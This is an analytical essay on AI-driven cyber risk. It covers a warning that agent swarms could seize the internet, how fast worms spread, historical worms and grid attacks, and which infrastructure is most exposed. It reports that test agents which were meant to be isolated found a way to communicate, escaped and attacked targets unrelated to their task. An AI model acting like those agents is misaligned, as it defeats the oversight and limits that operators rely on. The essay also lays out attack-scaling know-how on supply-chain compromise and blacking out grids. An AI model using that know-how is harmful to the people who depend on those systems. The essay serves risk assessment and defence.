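A month before Anthropic published these experiments, its chief executive made a much larger claim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that a swarm might be able to seize "the entire internet" within 6–12 months and hold it through a lasting botnet. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The essay appeared on 12 September 2026, so his 6–12 months end between March and September 2027.

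*Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) summarises what the independent evaluator METR found about the July attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another discovered a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Amodei stresses that they attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group. The harm was small, but he argues that a more capable swarm with the same disregard for its instructions could have been catastrophic. He also believes that AI abilities are growing faster than before because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI.

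Several security experts rejected the conclusion. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, even for AI agents. The internet consists of many different networks and technologies, and Dhamani asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea far-fetched and complained that Amodei had not stated the premises needed to get from the concept to reality. Lee's point about the leash was part of the same debate.

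Others questioned the evidence from July. Sabin notes that OpenAI had turned off safety filters for the test in which its agents escaped. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist quoted by Ortutay (2026) in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, said that the agents did what they had been trained to do and that the security around them was extremely lax. These are good objections to the idea that the agents rebelled, but they are less reassuring about malicious use, because an attacker can pick a model without filters and has no reason to confine it. Amodei's scenario also assumes agents that disregard what people want. If the operator is malicious, the argument does not need that assumption and depends instead on what the agents can do.

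Some people also defended the warning. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, since they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson of Ivanti, which sells software for managing company computers, argued that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could be seriously disruptive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei that companies should pace AI development, but he did not endorse the botnet forecast in the statement Franzen quotes.

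The premise that large numbers of agents can coordinate an attack is well supported, because they did so in July. The premise that agents' abilities are improving quickly is also well supported, for example by the rise from 6 to 81 percent in the Palisade test.

The weak point is the step from a swarm inside a company to a botnet that nobody can switch off. The July agents used OpenAI's models and never had to find their own computing power. Anthropic's October experiments tested this step, but with small models. The models that can move between ordinary machines are much less capable than the ones behind Amodei's warning, which are too large to move easily. According to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), a Reuters report, Anthropic suggests that small models might break into data centres and gain far more computing power. That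 is possible, but no small model in these tests captured enough hardware to run a much larger one. Better open-weight models would narrow the gap in capability even without access to data centres.

The damage estimate is easier to defend than the claim of a takeover. Worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could plausibly have cost $100 billion without controlling most of the internet. Ortutay recalls a precedent for Madduluri's argument about shared providers. In 2024, one security company's faulty update grounded flights and disrupted banks and hospitals around the world. Still, a botnet does damage on this scale only if it disables something important, and Amodei gave few details of how that would happen. Nothing in the tests supports the claim of control over the "entire internet", and the 6–12 month period is Amodei's own extrapolation.

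A more modest version of the warning is plausible, in which a botnet of small-model agents spreads slowly across badly secured devices and is very hard to remove completely. Zhou and Freeman expect it to take days to double in size. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, told Reuters that such a system might be difficult to contain. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the research interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" and no security crisis in a small model running on cheap televisions. Martin is right about the present danger, since these models still fail to complete the process. His objection will be weaker if small models reach the level of GLM-5.2, because the badly secured devices are already in people's homes.

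## How fast an attack can spread

A botnet that takes days to double in size would grow more slowly than ordinary worms, which have doubled within hours and in one case within seconds. The damage an AI attack could do depends partly on how fast it spreads compared with how fast people can act to stop it.

### A model of worm spread

The logistic model, which epidemiologists also use for diseases, describes how a worm spreads through a limited number of machines:

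dI/dt = rI(1 − I/N)

Here t is time, I is the number of infected machines, and N is the total number of machines the worm could infect. The left-hand side, dI/dt, is the rate at which I grows. The growth rate r is the number of new infections each infected machine causes per unit of time at the start, when almost every target is still uninfected. At that stage, I/N is close to zero and I doubles every (ln 2)/r, or about 0.69/r. As the worm runs out of targets, the term in brackets shrinks towards zero and growth stops.

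If a worm starts on one of one million vulnerable machines, it will have infected half of them after about 20 doublings (log₂(999,999)).

| Share infected | Doublings | If the number doubles every 10 minutes | If it doubles every 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 13.3 | 2.2 hours | 3.3 days |
| 50 percent | 19.9 | 3.3 hours | 5 days |
| 99 percent | 26.6 | 4.4 hours | 6.6 days |

The doubling time matters far more than the number of machines. Increasing the number of vulnerable machines to a hundred million would add fewer than seven doublings. Two-thirds of the time to the halfway point passes before the worm reaches 1 percent of its targets. Defenders who notice it then have about 40 hours to protect half the machines from the slower worm and 66 minutes to protect them from the faster one.

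A fixed worm can spread faster than an AI agent because it carries its exploit with it and can try the next machine at once, while an agent has to run a large model at every step. The University of Toronto worm that Guan and colleagues built installed copies on an average of 20 of 33 machines in seven days. Fitting the logistic model to that result gives a doubling time of about 30 hours. At that rate, the worm would need 25 days to reach half of a network of a million machines, though this is a rough estimate from a small network. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, an analyst firm's commentary, cites the seven days as evidence that such attacks still take time. The conclusion is right, but the growth rate is a better measure because the researchers chose the length of the runs.

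Patching slows a fixed worm much more than it slows an agent that can find another way in. In the logistic model, if the worm picks its targets at random, its growth rate r also depends on how many machines are vulnerable, because attempts on the others fail. Once owners have patched nine-tenths of the vulnerable machines, the worm has a tenth as many targets and takes ten times as long to double.

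But adapting can make a worm easier to detect. In The New York Times' *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer 'worms' with AI* (2026), Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, warns that AI worms behave strangely enough to trigger security defences.

An attacker can have both speed and adaptability. AI can find the vulnerability and write the exploit before the attack, and a small worm with fixed code can then use the exploit to spread. This worm would spread faster than any worm that runs an AI model during the attack, and it would not need computing power for a model on the victims' machines.

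### Slammer, WannaCry and NotPetya

Three worms that predate AI agents show how well the model works. The figures for machines and cost come mainly from Halstead and Righetti.

| Worm | Speed | Machines hit | Cost | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer (2003) | Doubled every 8.5 seconds at first | At least 75,000 | Unverified claims of more than $800 million | Its own traffic clogged the networks; operators then blocked it |
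| WannaCry (2017) | Doubled about every 1.2 hours | About 230,000 | $1–4 billion | An accidental kill switch |
| NotPetya (2017) | By one account, 5,000 machines in ten minutes | About 670,000 | About $10 billion | It spread only within connected networks |

The logistic model predicts that the Slammer worm would reach 90 percent of 75,000 machines in less than three minutes. It took about ten, because the infected machines sent so much traffic that they slowed one another down. Ten minutes was still far too short for anyone to organise a defence. Slammer destroyed no data, and owners could clear it by restarting their machines.

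WannaCry reached 230,000 infections in about seven hours. At one doubling every 1.2 hours, a single infection would have needed about 21 hours to reach that number, so the worm must have started on several thousand machines or spread faster at first. The kill switch then stopped it from encrypting more files on most newly infected machines. The damage continued more slowly on networks that blocked the web address the switch depended on.

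NotPetya's spread doesn't fit a single logistic curve, because each company's network was a separate population. Unlike WannaCry, it did not search the internet for new victims. It spread very fast within a network, and could infect even patched machines by using passwords it collected from machines it had already infected. The shipping company Maersk lost almost all its data because its Ukrainian office was connected to the rest of its network. Maersk recovered partly because a blackout in Ghana had taken one crucial server offline before the worm arrived.

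The count of NotPetya infections is also poorly supported. Halstead and Righetti took one anonymous expert's estimate of 500,000 infections in Ukraine and scaled it up using Ukraine's share of known infections.

### Why elite exploits are scarce

In the early 2000s, individual hackers regularly released worms that reached hundreds of thousands or millions of machines. Microsoft and other companies responded with email filters and regular patches, and such outbreaks became rare. In the dataset that Halstead and Righetti use, WannaCry and NotPetya are the only major worms since 2009.

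They say this is because a damaging worm now needs what they call an elite exploit, one that spreads without user action, gives the attacker high privileges on the machine, and works on software that runs on more than ten million systems. They estimate that one costs between $100,000 and $10 million to develop.

The best evidence is the Shadow Brokers' leak of National Security Agency exploits. The agency's analysts had reportedly spent nearly a year developing EternalBlue, the exploit that both worms later used. The worms' other components were cheap by comparison. Programs that encrypt or wipe files as those worms did now sell for about $1,000.

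The timing supports this explanation too. In February 2017, security researchers found an early version of WannaCry that could not spread. The tools leaked on 14 April, and the finished worm appeared on 12 May. The Russian group behind NotPetya had started work on it in December 2016 and released it on 27 June 2017. A third worm, EternalRocks, used seven of the leaked tools but did no damage, and its developer shut it down after the press noticed.

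But all of these worms resulted from the same leak, so they count as one natural experiment rather than three. Russia and North Korea may also have had elite exploits of their own and saved them for espionage. Halstead and Righetti consider it possible either that the two countries had such exploits or that they lacked them, and point out that the exploits would be scarce in both cases.

A stronger reason for doubt is that anyone could download the leaked exploits, yet only states turned them into damaging worms before most systems were patched. Even WannaCry contained many errors. Turning an exploit into a worm was evidently not trivial, and an amateur with an elite exploit might still have failed. It is probably easier now, because an AI model that can write exploits is likely also good at the ordinary programming a worm requires.

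A demonstration in September 2026 showed how much faster skilled people can work with AI. Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) describes a worm that spreads through calls on the Chinese messaging app WeChat, on iPhones and Android phones. Using AI, researchers at Calif, a security company, took about two days to find the flaw and write a first exploit, and another week to build the worm. The worm takes over the victim's account while the phone is still ringing, then calls the victim's contacts. The researchers tested it on three of their own phones. According to The Next Web's *Researchers used AI to build a WeChat worm*, WeChat's owner, Tencent, confirmed the flaw and said that it had fixed it and had no reason to believe any users were affected.

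The gap between two days and EternalBlue's year is striking, but the comparison is not quite fair because the WeChat worm takes over accounts rather than whole devices. Even so, WeChat has more than a billion users, and the worm needs no action from them. The people involved were specialists, so the case is good evidence that AI saves experts time but weaker evidence that it would let an amateur do the same work.

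### How the 2017 worms might have cost $100 billion

WannaCry had a kill switch, NotPetya stayed mostly within Ukrainian companies and their partners, and a patch for the main vulnerability had been available since March 2017. Halstead and Righetti used four methods to estimate what the worms might have cost without these limits.

1. They let WannaCry keep doubling every 1.2 hours, with no kill switch and no patched machines, and assumed that damage grows in proportion to infections. Four more hours would give $21 billion of damage, eight hours $210 billion and 13 hours $3.9 trillion.
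2. Ukraine's finance minister said that NotPetya had cost the country 0.5 percent of its GDP. The same share of world GDP is $408 billion.
3. A Ukrainian official said that the worm had destroyed 5 percent of the country's computers. Halstead and Righetti put the cost of replacing the same share worldwide at $25 billion. However, the inputs they list (100 million computers at $500 each) multiply out to $50 billion.
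4. The insurance market Lloyd's published scenarios in 2019 in which a worm encrypts at least 30 million computers. They cost between $85 billion and $193 billion.

The trillions in the first method are clearly too high. WannaCry could infect at most about 400 million machines, and in the logistic model it would have infected about 205 million of them after the extra 13 hours, less than half the number that constant doubling gives. But running out of targets barely changes the eight-hour figure, because the worm would have infected only about 6 percent of the machines by then.

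The better reasons for a lower estimate are that owners would disconnect machines as news of the attack spread, and that damage grows more slowly than infections. If losing a tenth of its computers forces a company to close, losing the rest adds much less damage. Lloyd's estimated losses of about $2,600 to $2,800 per infected machine, compared with roughly $17,000 for NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti settled on a figure on the order of $100 billion, which seems reasonable, although the adjustment from the higher figures is partly a subjective guess.

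They also doubt that a worm could do much more today. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, and modern security software can detect when a machine suddenly starts contacting many others. They use a range of $10 billion to about $150 billion in damage for a present-day worm. This range excludes physical damage and worms that rewrite themselves after release.

### Shared suppliers and trusted updates

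An attacker who controls a widely used supplier can infect many of its customers at once, skipping most of the doublings. NotPetya started this way, in a compromised version of accounting software that 80 percent of Ukraine's domestic firms used. The firms' computers accepted it because it came from a trusted supplier.

In the example with one million machines, if a malicious update infects 100,000 at once, the attack needs only 3.2 more doublings to reach half of the machines. A worm that doubles every 10 minutes gets there in about half an hour instead of 3.3 hours. An attack that doubles every six hours gets there in 19 hours instead of five days. The slower attack saves much more time, so compromising a supplier helps a swarm of agents more than it helps a fast worm.

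An accident on 19 July 2024 showed how fast and how far an update can spread. The security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which their machines installed automatically. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft. That is about 200 times as many machines per minute as WannaCry infected. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion.

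The crashed computers still had their data. Even if the worldwide cost was twice Parametrix's figure, it came to less than $1,300 per machine, a small fraction of NotPetya's cost per machine. An update that wiped data would do much more harm, and withdrawing it would not bring the data back. The outage indicates how many machines a malicious update could reach, but an attacker would first have to break into the supplier and get the update past its checks. Suppliers can also limit the danger by sending each update to a small group of customers first.

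### The race between exploit and patch

Attackers now often exploit a vulnerability before a patch for it is released. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, measures the average time from the release of a patch to the first known attack on the vulnerability. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, that time fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, meaning that the first attack came, on average, a week before the patch. The average includes only vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, so it does not imply that every new vulnerability is attacked this quickly.

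Defenders have become slower to fix critical vulnerabilities. Organisations took 43 days to fix them fully in Verizon's 2026 survey of data breaches, up from 32 a year earlier, and the typical organisation had about 50 percent more of them to fix, according to CIS's *Security Stagflation*. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that 31 percent of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, and that exploited vulnerabilities overtook stolen passwords as a starting point for the first time in the survey's 19 years.

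AI is not to blame for most of this. The survey covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, before Mythos. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the change more to slow patching than to attackers' use of AI, though they expect new models to make the problem worse.

Some software is patched much faster than average. Halstead and Righetti think that for widely used programs, 90 percent of users install a patch within two weeks to three months. When attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, owners patched 80 percent of the servers within ten days.

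Even the Toronto worm's slow growth would be fast enough at 43 days, because it needs only about 25 days to reach half of a million machines. In November 2026 Switzerland's NCSC advised organisations to install critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours. A worm that doubles every 30 hours would not double even once in that time. Following the advice would also have stopped WannaCry's main exploit, since the patch came out two months before the attack. It would not stop a worm that doubles every 10 minutes and starts within hours of the patch's release, and it does not help against a vulnerability that has no patch yet. In those cases, the agency's other advice to connect fewer systems to the internet matters more.

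Patching quickly has its own risks. In November 2026, a series of outages in the United States affected Microsoft's email service, several banks, Apple, air traffic and an internal National Security Agency network. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress there was no sign of an orchestrated foreign attack and pointed to the rising rate of patching and upgrading (Matishak, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, 2026). The FBI had also found no evidence of malicious activity. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Senator Mark Warner acknowledged that the rush to patch systems before AI-equipped hackers reached them might be contributing to the outages (Political Wire, *Rush to Secure Systems May Be Causing Failures*, 2026).

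Rushed patches explain some of these outages better than others. Clayton linked the one at the National Security Agency to patching of PHP, a programming language that many websites use. But ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the halt to all US flights on 13 November followed the replacement of copper wiring with fibre-optic cable, which flooded an older system with data. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for its outage. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained that nobody had fully explained the outages. The outages are therefore weak evidence of how often fast patching causes failures, though the CrowdStrike case shows that one bad update can cause them on a very large scale.

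Operators who patch within a day have little time to test the update, but waiting leaves a known flaw open. The Homeland Security Secretary wanted to talk with companies about warning customers before a major update. Such a warning would help customers prepare for a failure but would not shorten the testing.

### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer, argues that AI currently favours attackers and may continue to do so for some time. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026), he accepts that AI has made some progress in securing software but considers it very effective at finding and exploiting flaws. Attackers also need only one flaw that works, and they don't have to care whether an exploit crashes some of the machines they try it on, whereas a hospital installing a patch has to care about crashes. Arun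 Sundararajan of New York University told ABC News that the ability to find flaws had improved dramatically but that fixing them had not sped up as much.

Defenders have a large advantage because they can search their software for flaws before they release it. If AI removes the flaws at that stage, attackers never get to use them. Halstead and Righetti estimate that this benefit would begin 6 to 12 months after suitable tools appear, as new software replaces old. AI can also write patches faster. If attackers and defenders use similar models, they may find the same flaws, so each repair would remove a flaw that an attacker would have used. This overlap is uncertain because different models and instructions may find different flaws.

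Defenders benefit only if they have access to good models. David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who reviewed the worm paper, told The New York Times that the technology should be distributed more broadly so that people can fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic extended access to Mythos to 150 more organisations in June 2026. Wider access also gives attackers more chances to obtain the same tool, but restricting it only delays them, and more defenders can use that delay if they have access.

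Halstead and Righetti expect the risk of worms to rise for between two weeks and three months after the release of a model that is better at finding and exploiting flaws. AI speeds up finding flaws, writing exploits and writing patches, but does much less to get patches installed. They consider the longer-term effect ambiguous. But if better models keep appearing every few months, a new period of higher risk could begin before the previous one has ended.

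The balance also differs between targets. A phone that updates itself and gets a new operating system every year is likely to benefit from AI-checked software soon. Much critical infrastructure runs on equipment that its owners replace far less often. Geller (2026), in *'What the hell is going on?'*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems not designed for present threats. AI can keep finding flaws in those systems long after their makers stop issuing patches.

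## What it would take to black out a power grid

Power companies own a lot of this ageing equipment, but finding a flaw in it is only a small part of causing a large blackout. Grid operators run their systems so that losing any one power station or line does not cause a blackout, because such losses happen regularly by accident. An attacker therefore has to cause many failures at once, or failures that take a long time to repair.

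### How a grid keeps its balance

A grid can store only a little electricity, so its power stations must always produce almost exactly as much as customers are using. CSIS's *AI for the Grid*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, explains that operators watch this balance continuously and call on power stations as demand changes. They can read the balance from the frequency of the alternating current, which should be 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. When a large power station fails, the frequency falls, and other stations and batteries raise their output. If they cannot make up the difference, the grid cuts off some customers to keep the power on for the rest.

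On 26 November 2026, a short circuit at one generating unit forced Israel's national electricity company to reduce the load, which cut off parts of several cities, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Отключения электричества в ряде городов страны* (2026). Cedar News' *Power Restored in Israel After Short Circuit Triggers 20-Minute Outages* (2026) reports that supply returned after about 20 minutes.

Larger failures can cascade, with one breakdown causing the next. Automatic switches disconnect a line or generator when the current, voltage or frequency leaves a safe range. The power from a disconnected line then moves to neighbouring lines, which may overload and disconnect too. In August 2003, a cascade that started with a few lines touching trees in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A software fault had silenced the control room's alarms, so the operators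 noticed the problem too late to contain the cascade.

The same switches protect the equipment, so after most cascades it is intact and operators can restart it within hours or days. A longer blackout would require preventing that restart.

### From the office network to the controls

A power company's office network handles email, billing and personnel records. It resembles any other company's network, so ordinary hacking skills work there. The operational technology that opens breakers and adjusts generators usually sits on a separate network behind its own defences. Its devices come from many makers and are arranged differently at every site, and an attacker needs some engineering knowledge to predict what a command will do.

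Attackers who take over the office network may still be unable to reach the controls, and even reaching the controls may not be enough to stop the power. The AI agents that attacked Taiwan in July 2026 probed energy companies, but no known outage followed. The hackers who attacked Polish wind and solar farms in December 2025 got much further and destroyed control devices, but the farms kept producing electricity.

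### Cyberattacks on grids so far

The first cyberattack known to have caused a blackout hit Ukraine on 23 December 2015. Hackers broke into three distribution companies and opened breakers at more than 50 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. CyOTE (2025), a US research programme on attacks against operational technology, traces the preparations back to May 2014, 19 months before the attack.

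The attackers also tried to slow the recovery by wiping computers and flooding the companies' call centres with fake calls. Staff restored power within one to six hours by travelling to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, according to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes. Repairing the computer systems took months. Investigators from E-ISAC, an electricity industry body, and SANS ICS, a training institute, rated the overall effect on Ukraine's power system as low.

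In December 2016, hackers cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour, using software written specifically to operate grid equipment. Later analysis suggested that they also hoped to damage equipment during the recovery but made mistakes.

Russia had every reason to launch more damaging cyberattacks after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) notes that its cyberattacks on communications and energy in the opening weeks were limited and that Ukraine recovered quickly. By late 2022, missile and drone strikes had brought the Ukrainian grid close to collapse, which no cyberattack had done. *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russian strikes were still causing long blackouts in Kyiv that December, while the hackers had replaced the homepage of the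 city's electricity distributor with propaganda.

The attack on Poland on 29 December 2025 was broader than the Ukrainian ones but did less harm. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national incident response team, describes destructive attacks on more than 30 wind and solar farms and on a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. Grid operators lost their remote connection to the farms. At the plant, where suspicious activity had begun in March, security software blocked the program meant to wipe the computers. CERT Polska concluded that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if the attackers had stopped all the farms from generating.

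Investigators later disclosed another attack from the same month, on a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attackers shut down its steam turbine, but the operators reacted quickly and no one lost heating, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). The attackers entered the control network by a route that CERT Polska had never seen in a real attack.

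Britain had a longer stoppage in July 2026, when hackers reportedly forced a small power plant to shut for four days. The government said there was never any risk to the wider energy system, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* (2026) notes that almost everything known about the case comes from one newspaper report. If that report is accurate, the plant took a long time to recover, though its customers presumably got electricity from elsewhere.

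### GovAI's $100 billion attack

GovAI examined what attackers would need in order to cause $100 billion of damage, which it estimates would require leaving about 100 million people without power for roughly a week.

That is 700 million person-days, so the estimate implies a loss of about $143 per person per day. As a rough check, official estimates put the cost of the 2003 blackout to the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion. Spread over 50 million people for one to two days, that is $40 to $200 per person per day before adjusting for inflation, so $143 is plausible.

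In Ukraine in 2015, 225,000 customers lost power for at most six hours, or about 56,000 customer-days. GovAI's scenario is about 12,000 times larger, hence its "four orders of magnitude." A customer is usually a household, and assuming 2.5 people in each lowers the ratio to about 5,000, which hardly changes the conclusion. At $143 a day, the Ukrainian blackout would have cost between about $8 million and $20 million.

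GovAI examined two ways to cause a blackout on this scale. One is to damage critical equipment that takes a long time to replace. Large transformers are the usual example, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on national security and advanced AI, warns that replacing them can take years. But protective devices exist to prevent such damage, operators can often route power around a broken transformer, and the attackers would have to succeed at many different sites. Even after Russia spent months firing explosives at Ukraine's substations and large transformers, the Ukrainian authorities prevented a complete collapse.

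The other way is to trigger a cascade and then keep the grid from recovering. Triggering one may take fewer successful attacks. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a scenario in which disrupting just nine transformers causes widespread outages. Keeping 100 million people without power for a week is much harder, because by then every utility would know it was under attack. Utility staff could disconnect the computers and work by hand, as staff in Ukraine did.

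GovAI found no single missing skill that rules out either approach. Different groups have already broken into utilities, written software for control equipment, coordinated the timing of attacks on several companies and interfered with recovery, but no one has combined these abilities at dozens or hundreds of targets. GovAI says the binding constraint is operational capacity, meaning enough skilled and coordinated effort to run all the attacks together.

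The more sites attackers break into, the more likely they are to be discovered. If they have secretly got into 100 sites, and each site has a 1 percent chance per month of discovering them, the chance that none does so within six months is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2 percent. The attackers could tolerate losing a few sites, but one discovery may lead to a warning that prompts every other utility to look for them. The figure is only an illustration, because real risks of discovery are neither equal nor independent.

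GovAI therefore considers the $100 billion scenario a poor basis for requiring expensive safeguards, and suggests that a $10 billion attack may be more useful for setting thresholds. At the same cost per person-day, an attack of that size would leave 10 million people without power for a week, still more than a thousand times the disruption in Ukraine.

### How fast the lights come back

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how quickly operators can restore a large grid whose equipment still works. It began shortly after 12:30 p.m. and cut power to more than 50 million people within seconds. Investigators traced it to a cascade of excessive voltages and found no sign of a cyberattack.

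Operators restarted the system using hydroelectric stations and connections to France and Morocco, then reconnected the country region by region. Portugal had its power back around midnight, and Spain's transmission grid was working again by about four in the morning. Even if everyone had been without power until then, the total would have been less than 40 million person-days, about a twentieth of GovAI's scenario.

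Recovery from an attack could take longer than it did in Spain and Portugal, where operators had working control systems and instrument readings they could trust, and nobody was trying to stop them. Still, an attacker who caused an equally complete collapse would have less than a day to prevent a similar recovery.

### The "Business Blackout" scenario

A better-known scenario has much higher losses. In *Business Blackout*, published in 2015 by Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, hackers disable 50 of the almost 700 generators in the north-eastern United States. The blackout leaves 93 million people without power across 15 states and Washington, D.C., according to Insurance Journal's summary of the report. It lasts about four days and costs $243 billion (Fortune, 2015). In a worse version, the hackers disable twice as many generators and the losses exceed $1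 trillion.

| Blackout | People cut off | Duration | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours | Up to 56,000 (customer-days) |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | More than 50 million | Up to about 16 hours | Under 40 million |
| *Business Blackout*, milder version | 93 million | About 4 days | About 370 million |
| GovAI's scenario | 100 million | About 7 days | About 700 million |

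The milder version is about half the size of GovAI's blackout but costs more than twice as much, or around $650 per person-day, more than four times GovAI's figure. Much of the difference arises because Lloyd's and Cambridge included indirect losses, such as those of companies whose suppliers had to close, and reduced economic output for years afterwards. They also assumed lasting damage to generators, which slows recovery, and chose a region that includes New York and Washington.

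At $650 per person-day, a blackout would cause $100 billion of damage after only about 150 million person-days, or about 40 hours across the same 15 states. GovAI's figure of a week therefore depends heavily on how one counts the cost, though even the 40-hour blackout would be more than 2,000 times the size of Ukraine's.

The two studies also answer different questions. Insurers want to know how much they would pay if the attack happened, so Lloyd's and Cambridge could assume that a group of terrorists or disgruntled insiders had disabled 50 generators, which is the step GovAI considers difficult. The $1 trillion figure is a reasonable warning about the consequences of a very successful attack, but it isn't evidence that anyone could carry one out.

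### Which parts of the task AI makes easier

Bahrami and colleagues agree with GovAI about what has held attackers back. They describe cyber operations as limited by how quickly people can study targets and write exploits, and by how many operations a team can run at once. They argue that AI lifts these limits. A swarm of AI agents could attack many targets together and return to them faster than defenders could repair the damage, so damage that would be reversible after a single attack would become permanent.

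This is the most serious reason not to be reassured by GovAI's study, because capable agents would relieve the shortage of skilled labour. They could also shorten the preparation. In the example with 100 sites, cutting it from six months to one week would raise the chance of staying hidden from 0.2 percent to about 78 percent. But agents that work faster tend to produce more detectable activity, so the monthly risk of discovery would probably rise.

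AI already helps with the earlier stages of an attack, finding targets and getting in. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, including one on infrastructure by a highly capable group. They estimated that AI helped most with gaining access, running malicious code and causing the final damage, a broad category that includes wiping files. They warn against using their exact numbers to make decisions, and the AI systems they considered are now a year old. In August 2026, US officials said hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device common in critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026).

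Small generators seem to be the targets best suited to what agents can do now. The research laboratory Johns Hopkins APL (2025) argues that spreading generation over many solar panels and batteries makes a grid more resilient, because an attacker has to disrupt far more targets. That holds if each target takes separate effort to attack. In Poland, many of the damaged devices still had their factory passwords, and CERT Polska says that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts across several sites. Phil Tonkin of the security company Dragos said of the British case that such attacks are often very repeatable and "could be deployed at scale". An agent that can try 1,200 websites can try as many small generators, and APL's argument is much weaker if most of those generators share the same flaws.

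AI helps attackers much less with the physical side of an attack. They can rehearse a break-in on copied software but can rarely rehearse the failure of a particular regional grid, whose response depends on the weather, demand and which power stations are running. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) calls human operators a "non-digital barrier" between attackers and effects, and warns that replacing them with AI could weaken that barrier. For now, software cannot stop a crew from driving to a substation and closing a breaker. The argument that repeated attacks could cause permanent damage holds only if attackers keep their access after operators start disconnecting equipment, and Bahrami and colleagues give no example of that on a grid.

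Losing control of the attack would probably make a very large blackout less likely. Bahrami and colleagues cite the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, who argues that attackers who gain speed, intensity or control tend to lose some of the other two. An attacker who does not care about control might therefore gain speed and intensity. But a blackout across half a country requires many failures at once, and agents that strike whenever they find an opening would mostly cause separate local failures, each of which would give other utilities a warning.

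### Who would be willing

GovAI thinks the states most capable of a $100 billion attack may already be able to carry one out and mainly lack a reason to do so. Such an attack on the United States would invite retaliation or a wider war, so it is unclear how better AI would affect what these states do in peacetime. Their incentives change in wartime, and states have used smaller attacks to support military operations. Caracas briefly lost power as US forces entered Venezuela, and Bahrami and colleagues describe the outage as a cyber operation that helped the mission but did not decide its outcome.

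Fear of retaliation deters attackers only if the victim can identify them. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI may make attacks more tempting by making them harder to trace. Recent cases suggest that doubts about the culprit are common but often limited. CERT Polska linked the attack on Poland to a group associated with Russia's security service, while the companies ESET and Dragos blamed a different Russian group (The Hacker News, 2026), but both explanations point to the Russian government. The British case is less settled, as Robert M. Lee, who runs Dragos, thinks that Iran was probably responsible but that "probably isn't enough in geopolitics".

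*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that small non-state groups, such as terrorist groups, may be more willing than states to attack infrastructure because they are less accountable and less afraid of retaliation. They are also the furthest from having the skills and organisation to do it. GovAI replies that an AI system capable of making up for that lack would probably let the same groups do something worse in another field first. This is a good reason not to design safeguards around the grid alone, but it gives little reassurance about the harm these groups could do.

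Most criminals want money, and a regional blackout would mainly bring them attention from governments. They could still cause a smaller blackout by accident, for example if agents sent to extort a utility interfered with equipment they did not understand.

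## Which other infrastructure is most exposed

Large grids are hard to black out partly because their operators plan for losing any one power station or line. Many other services have less margin, and some small utilities don't even have a firewall. Four tests help to compare them:

- **Equipment:** how much of it attackers can reach from the internet, and how much is out of date.
- **Suppliers:** how far many operators depend on the same company.
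- **Speed:** how soon an outage harms people.
- **Manual work:** how well staff can keep the service going by hand.

In the table, "high" means more exposed.

| Sector | Equipment | Suppliers | Speed | Manual work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | High: controllers open to the internet, many flaws with no patch | Medium: separate utilities, shared contractors | Medium: hours to days | Medium: feasible at one plant, hard at many |
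| Health care | Medium: old machines, mostly inside hospital networks | High: shared laboratories and billing firms | High: minutes to hours | Medium: paper can replace records but not laboratories |
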